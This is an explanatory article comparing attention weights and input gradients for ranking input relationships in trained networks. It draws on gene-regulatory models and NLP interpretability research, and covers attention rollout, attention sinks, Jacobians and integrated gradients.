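# Input gradients and attention weights as ways of finding relationships between a model's inputs

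## Two ways to read relationships out of a trained network

Researchers use attention weights and input gradients to find out which inputs to a trained neural network are related. A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, which a training procedure adjusts on examples until the function predicts well. A network that learns to translate must learn which words correspond to which, and one that learns to predict gene activity must learn something about which genes go together. These networks don't store the relationships as a list, but researchers can use either attention weights or input gradients to produce one, with the strongest pairs at the top. The two lists may differ.

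Gene activity is a good first example. A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, and biologists measure its activity by counting the RNA copies, nowadays in single cells. In *Central Dogma Transformer II*, Ota (2026) trained a network on cells from a human leukemia line in which experimenters had turned down one site in the genome at a time. The network receives the activity of 2,361 genes in a cell and a numerical description of the DNA around the targeted site. It predicts how much the activity of each of these genes differs from its average in undisturbed cells.

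A biologist may want to learn from the network which genes influence which. *scPRINT* (Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a gene network as a map of the interactions in a cell. A gene regulatory network is the part of this network that controls how active the genes are, and most methods look there for links from transcription factors (proteins that turn genes up or down) to their target genes. A reliable map would help predict how a cell responds to a drug or to the loss of a gene. With 2,361 genes there are about 5.6 million ordered pairs, and the training data don't label any of them as related or unrelated. Ota still gets a number for pairs of genes in two ways, from a table of attention weights and from a table of derivatives.

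### Attention weights

Ota's network is a transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer computes with vectors (ordered lists of numbers), so it first converts each input item into a vector, called the item's embedding. In Ota's network, each gene's embedding has 512 entries and combines a learned vector for the gene's identity with a vector computed from its measured activity, so the same gene has a different embedding in different cells. Kalfon and colleagues also include the gene's location in the genome, because neighboring genes tend to share regulatory DNA.

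At this stage the vector for one gene contains nothing about the activity of any other gene in the cell. Attention layers are where the vectors mix. For every position i, with vector xᵢ, the layer computes three new vectors by multiplying xᵢ with three learned matrices:

qᵢ = xᵢW₁ (the query), kᵢ = xᵢW₂ (the key), vᵢ = xᵢW₃ (the value).

The names come from the idea of a lookup. The query belongs to the position that is about to receive information, the key determines how well another position matches that query, and the value is what the other position contributes if it does match. The layer measures the match between position i and position j with a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

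sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a key. The division by √d is a practical matter. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so scores would grow with the length of the vectors and make training harder.

A function with the name softmax then turns the scores for position i into shares:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

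The number αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in each row add up to 1. Finally the layer forms the weighted average αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ and passes it on as its output for position i. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

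In a cell with only three genes, A, B and C, a position's query might score 2 against A, 1 against B and 0 against C. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If C's score rises to 2 and the others stay the same, A's weight falls to 0.42. The weights always sum to 1, so a gene's weight can fall just because another gene's score has risen.

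The weights also have a direction. The weight from A to B depends on A's query and B's key, while the weight from B to A depends on B's query and A's key, so the two can differ widely. Ota uses this in a layer that connects genes to DNA. The genes supply the queries, and 896 segments of DNA supply the keys and values, so each gene gets its own distribution of weights over the segments. In the layer that connects genes to genes, the queries, keys and values all come from the genes, giving a 2,361 by 2,361 table of weights.

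One layer usually runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own three matrices and its own table of weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, as does Ota.

### Input gradients

The other approach leaves the inner workings of the network alone and treats it as a function from inputs to outputs. Write f for one output, say the predicted change in gene B, and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the inputs. The derivative of f with respect to xᵢ is

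The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the limit of [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)] / h as h shrinks to zero.

The input gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to one input. It is the derivative of the output with respect to that input, which can be approximated by changing the input slightly, holding the others fixed, and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. If raising the input for gene A from 5.00 to 5.01 raises the prediction for gene B from 3.00 to 3.02, the derivative is about 2. A value near zero means that the prediction hardly responds to A, and a negative value means that it falls as A rises.

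Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives for training, makes it unnecessary to nudge the inputs one by one. It works backward from an output through every layer and gives that output's derivatives with respect to all inputs in a single pass. Repeating the pass for each output fills in the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row j and column i is the derivative of output j with respect to input i. Ota computed the rows for the 100 genes that had responded most strongly in the experiment. *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of entry for a different sort of model, one that reconstructs each gene's activity from the activity of all the genes.

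A derivative holds for only one input. Ota evaluates it at the average activity of undisturbed cells and would get different numbers for a different cell. Karimi and Rezaeian (2026) explain in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, a review covering language processing and bioinformatics, that the gradient approximates a nonlinear network by a straight line, which is valid only close to the input and can mislead when the change is large. Silencing a gene completely may be such a change. Qi and colleagues address the problem by taking the derivative at a series of activity levels, which gives each pair of genes a sequence of sensitivities instead of one.

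### What "relationship" can mean

The biologist who wanted a list of related genes now has two lists, and whether either is the right one depends on what the biologist meant by "related". The word could mean at least three things, and much of the confusion about attention and gradients comes from switching between these meanings.

"Related" may mean that one position takes in information from another inside the network. This is the sense that attention weights measure most directly. If a head gives gene B a weight of 0.67 in the row for gene A, then B's value vector makes up 67 percent of the average that the head computes for A. The weight describes that one step exactly, because it is the number the network used.

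An attention weight describes only one step of the model's computation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that the vectors entering an attention layer may already contain information from other inputs. In the first layer, the vector at gene B's position describes B. A few layers up, it may also describe a dozen other genes, so a large weight on that position is hard to attribute to B alone.

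"Related" may also mean that an output of the network depends on an input, and the gradient measures this more directly. It captures the effect of a small change in the input along every path to that output, through the attention layers and the rest of the network. Ota contrasts an attention map, which reflects a single layer, with the Jacobian, which reflects the sensitivity of the whole model. An earlier paper in the same series, *Central Dogma Transformer* (Ota, 2026), describes attention as what the model considers on the way forward and gradients as a trace backward from the prediction.

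The biologist most likely has in mind a relation in the world, such as the protein made from gene A binding near gene B and changing how actively the cell copies it. Neither quantity measures this. Suppose gene C controls both A and B, so the two rise and fall together, but A has no effect on B. A network can predict B quite well from A. The derivative of the predicted B with respect to A may then be large. It would correctly describe the network, but turning down A in a real cell would not change B.

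This is a real possibility for many gene models because of how they are trained. According to Baek, Song and Lee (2025), in *Single-cell foundation models*, a common method is to hide some of a cell's genes and have the model predict them from the rest, which requires it to capture which genes are active together. That information helps with the prediction whatever causes the genes to be active together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, lists the idea that attention patterns directly reflect causal regulation among the field's largely untested assumptions. Qi and colleagues are just as cautious about experiments on the model itself. Setting one gene's input to zero and observing the prediction for another shows the model's reliance on the first gene, but in their view this reliance is neither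 true causality nor the full correlation between the two.

Ota tries to narrow the gap by giving the network separate attention layers for DNA, for RNA and for the step from DNA to RNA, so that each table of weights corresponds to a type of biological relationship. This establishes what the rows and columns represent, but experiments are still needed to determine whether a large weight marks a real regulatory link. *ADInteractome*, a study of gene interactions in Alzheimer's disease, more cautiously uses attention to rank pairs as hypotheses and does not treat a single raw weight as direct evidence of a molecular interaction.

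Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, as opposed to relationships in the world. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping faithfulness separate from the other things people want from an explanation, and for treating it as a matter of degree because there may be no method that can meet an all-or-nothing standard. Bastings and Filippova contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is roughly how well an explanation fits human intuition. An engineer debugging a model needs faithfulness above all, because the model may well be doing something no human would expect.

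A ranking can be faithful to the model but wrong about the cell, as in the example with gene C, where a faithful ranking puts A and B near the top. A ranking could also recover known regulatory links from an internal layer although the final prediction makes little use of them. That ranking would be useful to the biologist but would reveal little about how the model predicts. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026) write in *Transformer models in genomics* that even an attribution faithful to the model is a hypothesis about biology and needs support from a laboratory experiment or similar evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, describes confusing such scores with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation.

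### Influence and interaction

A second ambiguity is what counts as a relationship between a pair of variables. Each entry of the Jacobian describes the influence of one input on one output. In Ota's model the inputs and outputs are both genes, so the Jacobian looks like a table of relationships between genes. But people also say that two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

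In f = x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ by 1 raises f by 1 whatever the value of x₂, so both inputs influence the output but do not interact. In f = x₁x₂ they do interact, because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises f by 2 when x₂ is 2, by 5 when x₂ is 5, and by 0 when x₂ is 0. A gene that needs two transcription factors at once would behave somewhat like this, since adding more of one has no effect while the other is missing.

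The second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ distinguishes the two cases. It measures how fast the sensitivity to x₁ changes as x₂ changes. For the sum, the sensitivity to x₁ is always 1, so the second derivative is 0. For the product, the sensitivity to x₁ is x₂, so the second derivative is 1.

First derivatives at a single point can fail to distinguish a sum from a product. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ have a derivative of 1 with respect to each input, so ranking inputs by their gradients would treat the two functions as identical. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge a similar limitation, that a list with one score per word leaves out the dependencies between words.

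Attention weights do not measure interactions either, even though each weight relates a pair of inputs. With the weights held fixed, an attention layer adds up value vectors, each multiplied by a constant. This sum has the same form as the first function, so a large weight gives an input more influence without making its effect depend on any other input. Interactions can arise within the attention layer, because the weights themselves change with the inputs through the products of queries and keys, and in the layers that follow. The size of a weight does not indicate how much interaction occurs.

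Some biological questions are specifically about interactions. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one genetic variant depends on another, and Karimi and Rezaeian describe searches for such combinations in disease. Such a study needs something other than first derivatives, even accurate ones.

### From language processing to biology

The comparison between attention and gradients began in language processing. Machine translation researchers had displayed attention weights since the mid-2010s to see which source words a network used for each translated word. Around 2019, a series of papers, mostly on text classifiers, began to dispute whether such weights faithfully show which words a prediction depends on. Biologists adopted the transformer soon afterward, treating a cell as a sentence and its genes as the words, and they now regularly use both attention and gradients to explain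 their models. *MultiFlow*, a model of how cells respond to perturbations, ranks pairs of its internal features by attention and then uses average absolute gradients to link those features to genes. The dispute over attention has also reached biology. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a study of gene activity in blood, checks its attention ranking against other measures of importance and cites the earlier work on language as the reason for concern.

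## From attention weights to a ranking of pairs

A ranking needs one score for each pair of inputs, but a trained transformer produces many attention weights per pair. BERT-base, a widely studied language model that predicts hidden words in a text, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces 144 tables of 400 weights. To rank the pairs, researchers choose which entries to use, combine the heads and layers, average over examples and then sort. There is no standard way to do this, so two people with the same network can end up with different rankings.

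Obtaining the tables takes little extra computation, because the model computes the weights anyway. Some fast implementations never store a whole table, but a researcher can recompute the weights from the vectors that enter the layer. A gradient requires at least one backward pass. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that computing their attention scores took about an eighth of the time of one backward pass on a language model with 8 billion parameters, even with the recomputation.

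### Choosing the entries

The attention weights between two genes can differ by direction, so a researcher can rank the two directions separately or average them into one score. The average suits a symmetric relation, such as two protein residues touching, but it doesn't show which gene is the transcription factor and which is the target. If the directions are kept separate, each row of the attention matrix belongs to the position that receives information, so when a network uses a transcription factor to predict its target, the large weight should be in the target's row.

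One row of attention weights may be the natural one to read when looking for the inputs that matter for a prediction. BERT places a special token, [CLS], at the start of each text, and a classifier built on BERT uses only the final vector of that token. Most researchers therefore read the weights from [CLS] to the words. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) compared these with the weights from the words to [CLS]. He trained small networks on one direction or the other to find the words that annotators had marked as reasons for a label, and scored them by F1, which is 1 for a perfect selection. For the sentiment of film reviews, the weights from [CLS] scored 0.397 and the reverse 0.269. For hate speech, the reverse was slightly better, at 0.503 against 0.484.

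In translation, moving to the next row of attention weights can change the result considerably. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, matched German words to English ones by taking the largest weight in a row. The best layer had an alignment error of 47.7 percent when they used the row in which the network outputs an English word. The error fell to 29.8 percent when they used the next row, in which the network receives that word as input and predicts the following one.

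When an input spans several tokens, there is also a choice of how to combine their weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the weights within a sentence, so a long sentence can score highly just because it is long. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) instead scores regions of an image by their average weight per token.

### Combining the heads

Suppose a layer has two heads and three inputs, the genes A, B and C. The table lists the weights between different genes. The remaining weight in each row goes to the gene itself.

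| Pair (from → to) | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| B → C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C → B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| C → A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B → A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A → C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The mean ranks B → C first and A → B second, while the maximum ranks A → B first and B → C third. Averaging the two directions of each pair still gives different top pairs. B–C leads by the mean, with 0.405 against 0.325 for A–B, while A–B leads by the maximum, with 0.59 against 0.55.

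The mean over heads favors pairs that get some weight from many heads. If only one head has learned the relationship of interest, the mean can rank its pairs low, since one head among BERT's 144 can add at most 0.007 to a pair's score. The maximum over heads would keep that head's large weights, but also those of a head that merely links each position to its neighbor.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example of heads differing this much, in which a language model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the game report. Using only the useful head would be ideal, but that requires knowing which one it is. Protein researchers often select heads using known contacts and subtract a background level from each pair's score (the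 average product correction).

### Combining the layers

Another problem is that the positions in a late layer no longer stand for single inputs. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure how much each input word contributes to the vectors inside BERT. They found that a word's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks from layer to layer, but usually remains the largest single contribution.

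*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) measured how widely the influence on an internal vector spreads over the inputs. On a scale from 0 (one input has all the influence) to 1 (all inputs have equal influence), Transformers for three text classification tasks averaged between 0.48 and 0.76. Attention weights agreed better with the importance of the internal vectors than with the importance of the words. Forcing many of the weights to exactly zero further lowered their agreement with word importance.

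Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the inputs. It takes account of the skip connection, which adds the vector entering an attention layer to the layer's output, so that each position keeps its old content alongside the new. If A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere), rollout computes

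Â⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5 A⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 I

for each of the L layers and multiplies the results:

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · Â⁽²⁾ · Â⁽¹⁾.

The entry Rᵢⱼ is the score of input j for final position i. The matrix product multiplies the weights along every path from j to i and adds up the paths. Suppose gene B's weight on C is 0.5 in the first layer, and A's weight on B is 0.6 in the second. After halving, this path adds 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 to the score of C for A, even if A's direct weight on C is zero in both layers.

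Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They first ranked the words by ablation, replacing each word in turn with a placeholder and recording the change in the prediction. They then compared this ranking with the rankings from attention, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with ablation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation with input gradients was 0.46 for the raw weights and 0.54 for rollout. Rollout clearly helped here, but the first layer's raw weights had a correlation of 0.69 with ablation, which fits the idea that mixing makes the later layers' weights less reliable. In a sentiment model, neither raw weights nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with gradients.

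Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from each input, so a path counts for as much as its narrowest pipe. Flow did slightly better against gradients, with 0.61, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of positions. For the 2,361 genes in Ota's model, the fourth power is about 31 trillion.

The factor 0.5 in rollout appears to be a poor assumption. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split each vector leaving an attention block of BERT-base into the part from its own position and the part from all other positions. Measured by vector length, the part from other positions made up 18.8 percent on average. Rollout's formula implies 48.6 percent, and the attention weights alone imply 97.1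 percent. The error compounds when the layers are multiplied. If we treat these figures as shares and ignore content that leaves a position and returns, about 8 percent of a word's original content stays in place through 12 layers at the measured rate, compared with 0.03 percent at rollout's rate.

Rollout also ignores the part of the network that turns the final vector into a prediction, as Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) point out in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*. If an image model is choosing between "cat" and "dog", rollout therefore gives the same map for both answers, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes. In models where each position receives information only from earlier ones, rollout favors the start of the sequence unless the researcher corrects for it. Mihaila found that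 rollout can also do worse than the raw weights it is meant to improve. On film reviews, it matched the words marked by annotators with an F1 of 0.133, compared with 0.327 for the last layer's average weights and 0.258 for random choices.

### Averaging and sorting

Attention weights are easy to average over examples in gene models, because the same pair of genes occurs in every cell. But an average hides relationships that hold only in some cells. A pair with a weight of 0.2 in one cell out of 20 and almost zero in the rest averages about 0.01, the same as a pair with a weight of 0.01 in every cell.

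Since every row of a softmax table sums to 1, the number of inputs also affects the scores. A weight of 0.05 is average in a row of 20 words but 118 times the average in a row of 2,361 genes. Averaging over texts of different lengths without rescaling therefore favors pairs from short texts. Even within one table, the rows are hard to compare, because a gene's only relevant partner can receive nearly all the weight in its row, while ten equally relevant partners can receive at most 0.1 each.

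Sorting attention weights produces a ranking even when the weights are nearly equal. If a row of 2,361 weights is almost uniform, each is close to 0.00042, and tiny differences that may be noise determine which gene comes first. Abnar and Zuidema saw almost uniform weights above the third of their six layers, and the raw weights of the third and fourth layers had correlations of about −0.1 with the ablation. DNA models that spread attention over hundreds of segments can have the same problem. The ranked list doesn't show how close the weights were, so it makes sense to inspect their spread before sorting them.

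### Weights that carry little information

An attention layer multiplies each position's weight by its value vector, so the position's contribution depends on both. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution from a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

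In their 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore replace the weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the whole contribution,

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) = vⱼ W₄.

Here W₄ is the matrix that maps a head's output back to the embedding dimension. The combined score for all heads is the length of the sum of their vectors αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). Adding the vectors' lengths instead can give a large score when two heads contribute opposite vectors, even though the layer's output hardly changes.

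The correction matters most for tokens with little content. BERT gives large weights to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector, so the two factors largely cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. In the translation experiment, the new score lowered the best layer's alignment error from 29.8 to 25.0 percent. The choice of layer made a much bigger difference, since even with the new score the error averaged 60.4 percent across layers.

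Researchers call a token like [SEP] an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but holds little information. In language models that write text from left to right, the usual sink is the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received an average of 46.7 percent of all attention, and 83 percent in one layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports sinks in 99 percent of the heads of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The figure was still 91 percent on random tokens, so the meaning of the text can't be the main cause.

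The softmax probably causes attention sinks, at least in part. A head has to distribute a total weight of 1 even when no position holds anything useful to it. If most of the weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the output. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, and no sinks appeared. Qiu and colleagues kept the softmax but added a gate that can shrink a head's output directly, which cut the first token's share of the attention to 4.8 percent.

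A sink in a gene model could be mistaken for a master regulator, because it would look like one gene linked to nearly all the others. Deleting the first token from the tables might not help, because sinks can form elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that behave normally through the first 22 layers of a model and then turn into sinks. Sinks also may not be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the first token holds structured information about the whole input.

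Brunner and colleagues showed that when a sequence has more positions than a value vector has entries, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output, because the value vectors can't all be independent. If Ota's eight heads divide the 512 entries of an embedding equally, each value vector has 64 entries for 2,361 genes. A row of weights could then change in at least 2,296 independent directions without affecting the prediction. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect. In BERT, this removed the peak at [SEP]. The remaining weights can be negative, so they can no longer be read as shares.

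### The missing sign

Attention weights and value-vector lengths are never negative, so they can't show whether one gene raises or lowers the prediction for another. To get a sign, Cui and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, then average across heads and multiply across layers. An earlier method did the same but set all negative derivatives to zero.

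When the negative values were kept, the method gave sensible results on pictures of two animals, with positive scores on the animal in question and negative scores on the other. It did poorly on pictures with one animal. Cui and colleagues suggest that signed scores may be useful for genes with opposing effects, though they tested only images. Their score also needs a backward pass, so it is no longer a pure attention method.

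### Learning the combination from data

Researchers have begun to learn the rule for combining heads from data instead of choosing it in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give each head a coefficient and score a source, such as a sentence in a document, by the weighted sum of its attention across heads. To find the coefficients, they removed a random half of the sources at a time and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, for a total of 64,000 model runs. Once the coefficients are known, scoring the sources for a new answer doesn't require removing any of them.

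In tests on three language models, the method predicted the effects of ablation better than the plain average over heads or the size of the input gradient, and about as well as running many new ablations for every answer. The plain average was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, but the fitted combination still worked there. This suggests that the attention weights contained the information and that averaging had hidden it. Coefficients fitted on a general set of instructions also worked on news summaries and question answering. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies a similar idea to images, using the weights of all 1,152 heads as features to predict the effect of blocking a region.

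Mihaila fitted his combination to human judgment instead. His network takes 24 numbers per word, one for each direction of attention in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, and predicts whether annotators would mark the word. He trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third. It had the highest F1 on all three, with 0.398 for film reviews, 0.468 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.473 for hate speech. The result for ungrammatical sentences is weaker evidence for the network, because random choices scored 0.387 there, more than any of the fixed methods, and the margin of error on 0.468 was 0.079. When he scored the order of all the words instead of a selected set, some gradient methods did slightly better than the network on two of the tasks.

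The data used to fit a combination of heads determines what it measures. Coefficients fitted to ablation results are meant to measure faithfulness, while those fitted to annotators' choices are meant to measure plausibility. A biologist could also fit the heads to known regulatory links. Those links would then be training data, so only links left out of the fitting could be used to test whether the ranking finds anything new. Held-out links are also needed if the biologist tries every head and layer and keeps the one that best recovers the known links.

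## From input gradients to a ranking of pairs

Ranking pairs by gradients requires no rule for combining attention heads and layers, because backpropagation goes through all of them. A researcher still has to choose which output to differentiate, how to turn several derivatives into one number and how to average over examples. "The gradient" can therefore refer to several methods, some of which produce nearly unrelated rankings.

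### Choosing the output

A pair score needs an output that stands for one member of the pair. In a model that predicts the activity of every gene, the prediction for gene B can stand for B. The score for a pair is then an entry of the Jacobian,

Jⱼᵢ = ∂yⱼ / ∂xᵢ,

with gene i as the input and gene j as the output. A full table for 2,361 genes takes 2,361 backward passes per cell. The table has directions, as an attention table does, because the prediction for B may be sensitive to A when the prediction for A hardly responds to B. A text classifier is less convenient. It has one score for the whole text, so its gradient relates each word to the verdict but not to another word.

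A language model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so there are many possible outputs to differentiate. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) start with the usual choice, the logit of one word (its raw score before the softmax). Because picking one word is arbitrary when many next words would do, they also differentiate along the direction that changes the whole distribution most, or take the derivative of a measure of the model's confidence. They tried the whole-distribution score on a translation of Dante's *Inferno* by a Llama model. The score for "world" was concentrated on "mondo", the Italian word it obviously translates, while the score for a phrase with several possible renderings was spread over several source words. Each of these scores takes one backward pass, whereas the full Jacobian for one token takes as many passes as the model's internal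 vector has entries.

With two classes, the derivative of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit. That factor is the same for every word in a text, so using the probability instead of the logit doesn't change how the words rank within that text. But the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so confident predictions contribute very little to an average over many texts.

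### Keeping the pair

Many studies average the Jacobian entries into a single importance score per input. This loses the information about individual input-output pairs, as a small table with two inputs and two outputs shows.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Output C | 4 | 2 |
| Output D | 0 | 2 |
| Column average | 2 | 2 |

A and B get the same importance, even though A affects only C, while B affects both outputs. Ota's gene importance score is this kind of column average. It averages the absolute values over 100 output genes, so it ranks individual genes rather than pairs.

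*Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) uses a network to forecast the next state of each of N nodes, then computes the sensitivity of every forecast to the current state of every node. Averaging these sensitivities over time gives N × N scores to rank. The paper describes the result as a property of the fitted predictor, not proof of causation.

The predictor can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) uses a simulated zebrafish circuit of 36 neural units with known wiring. Models that predicted the activity very well had Jacobians that didn't match the true connections. The Jacobians matched closely when the search used information about which connections existed, but a biologist would usually want to get that information from the Jacobian.

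### Reducing a vector to one number

If each input is a single number, such as a gene's measured activity, the derivative is also a single number. Words enter a model as embeddings, so backpropagation returns a whole vector of derivatives for each word. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list the common ways to reduce it. For a gradient vector g and an embedding e, both with d entries, they are:

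- L1 norm: |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|
- L2 norm: √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)
- signed mean: (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_d) / d
- gradient × input: g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_d e_d

Three words with embeddings of only two entries are enough to make these scores disagree.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Signed mean | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (4, −3) | 7 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
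| B | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| C | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 3 | 2.2 | −1.5 | −4 |

Both norms rank A first and B last. Gradient × input gives B a much higher score than A, but ranking the pairs by the absolute value of that score puts C first and A last.

Liu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm is the largest effect, per unit of length, that a tiny nudge of the embedding can have on the chosen output. Word A scores highest because some nudge of its embedding would change the output a lot. But that nudge may not lead toward any real word, and A's actual embedding points in a direction that has little effect on the output, because its two products, 2 and −1.5, nearly cancel.

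*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input is set to zero. By this estimate, removing B should lower the output by about 3, and removing C should raise it by about 4. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers who study the internal parts of language models rediscovered the method and named it attribution patching.

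The norms discard the sign. The signed mean keeps a sign, but positive and negative entries of a vector can cancel even though the entries have no common meaning. In Lopardo and colleagues' example from a sentiment model, all the methods they tried gave the word "questionable" a high score. Of the gradient scores, only gradient × input showed that the word counted against a positive classification.

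### Units and zero points

The derivative depends on the units of the input. If a researcher expresses a gene's activity in thousands of RNA copies instead of single copies, the derivative becomes 1,000 times larger, and the gene may move to the top of the ranking even though the network's predictions haven't changed. Gradient × input avoids this because the input's value becomes 1,000 times smaller, so their product stays the same.

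But gradient × input depends on where zero lies on the input's scale. If an output rises by 2 for each degree of temperature, gradient × input is 40 at 20 degrees Celsius. The same temperature is about 293 kelvin, which gives a score of about 586. The plain derivative is 2 on both scales. The same issue arises with gene activity, where zero means a silent gene in raw counts but average activity after standardization.

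### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope at one point can badly overstate the effect of a large change. The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If f(x) = ReLU(x − 10), then at x = 11 the output and the derivative are both 1, so gradient × input is 11. This estimate implies that f would fall to −10 if x went to 0, but f would fall only to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) criticizes gradient × input for this kind of error, which comes from the constant term (here −10).

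The opposite error comes from saturation, where the derivative is zero because the function has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the derivative and gradient × input are both 0, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A gene would behave like this if its transcription factor were so abundant that slightly more or less made no difference. Ranking by gradient would put this pair last, even though silencing the factor would shut down the gene.

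Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average derivative along the line between them. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in f. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Applying the method to each output of a gene model gives a table like the Jacobian, in which each row adds up to the difference between that output's predictions at the input and at the baseline.

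A computer approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points, so integrated gradients needs one backward pass per point. With a baseline of zero and only one point, at the input itself, the method reduces to gradient × input.

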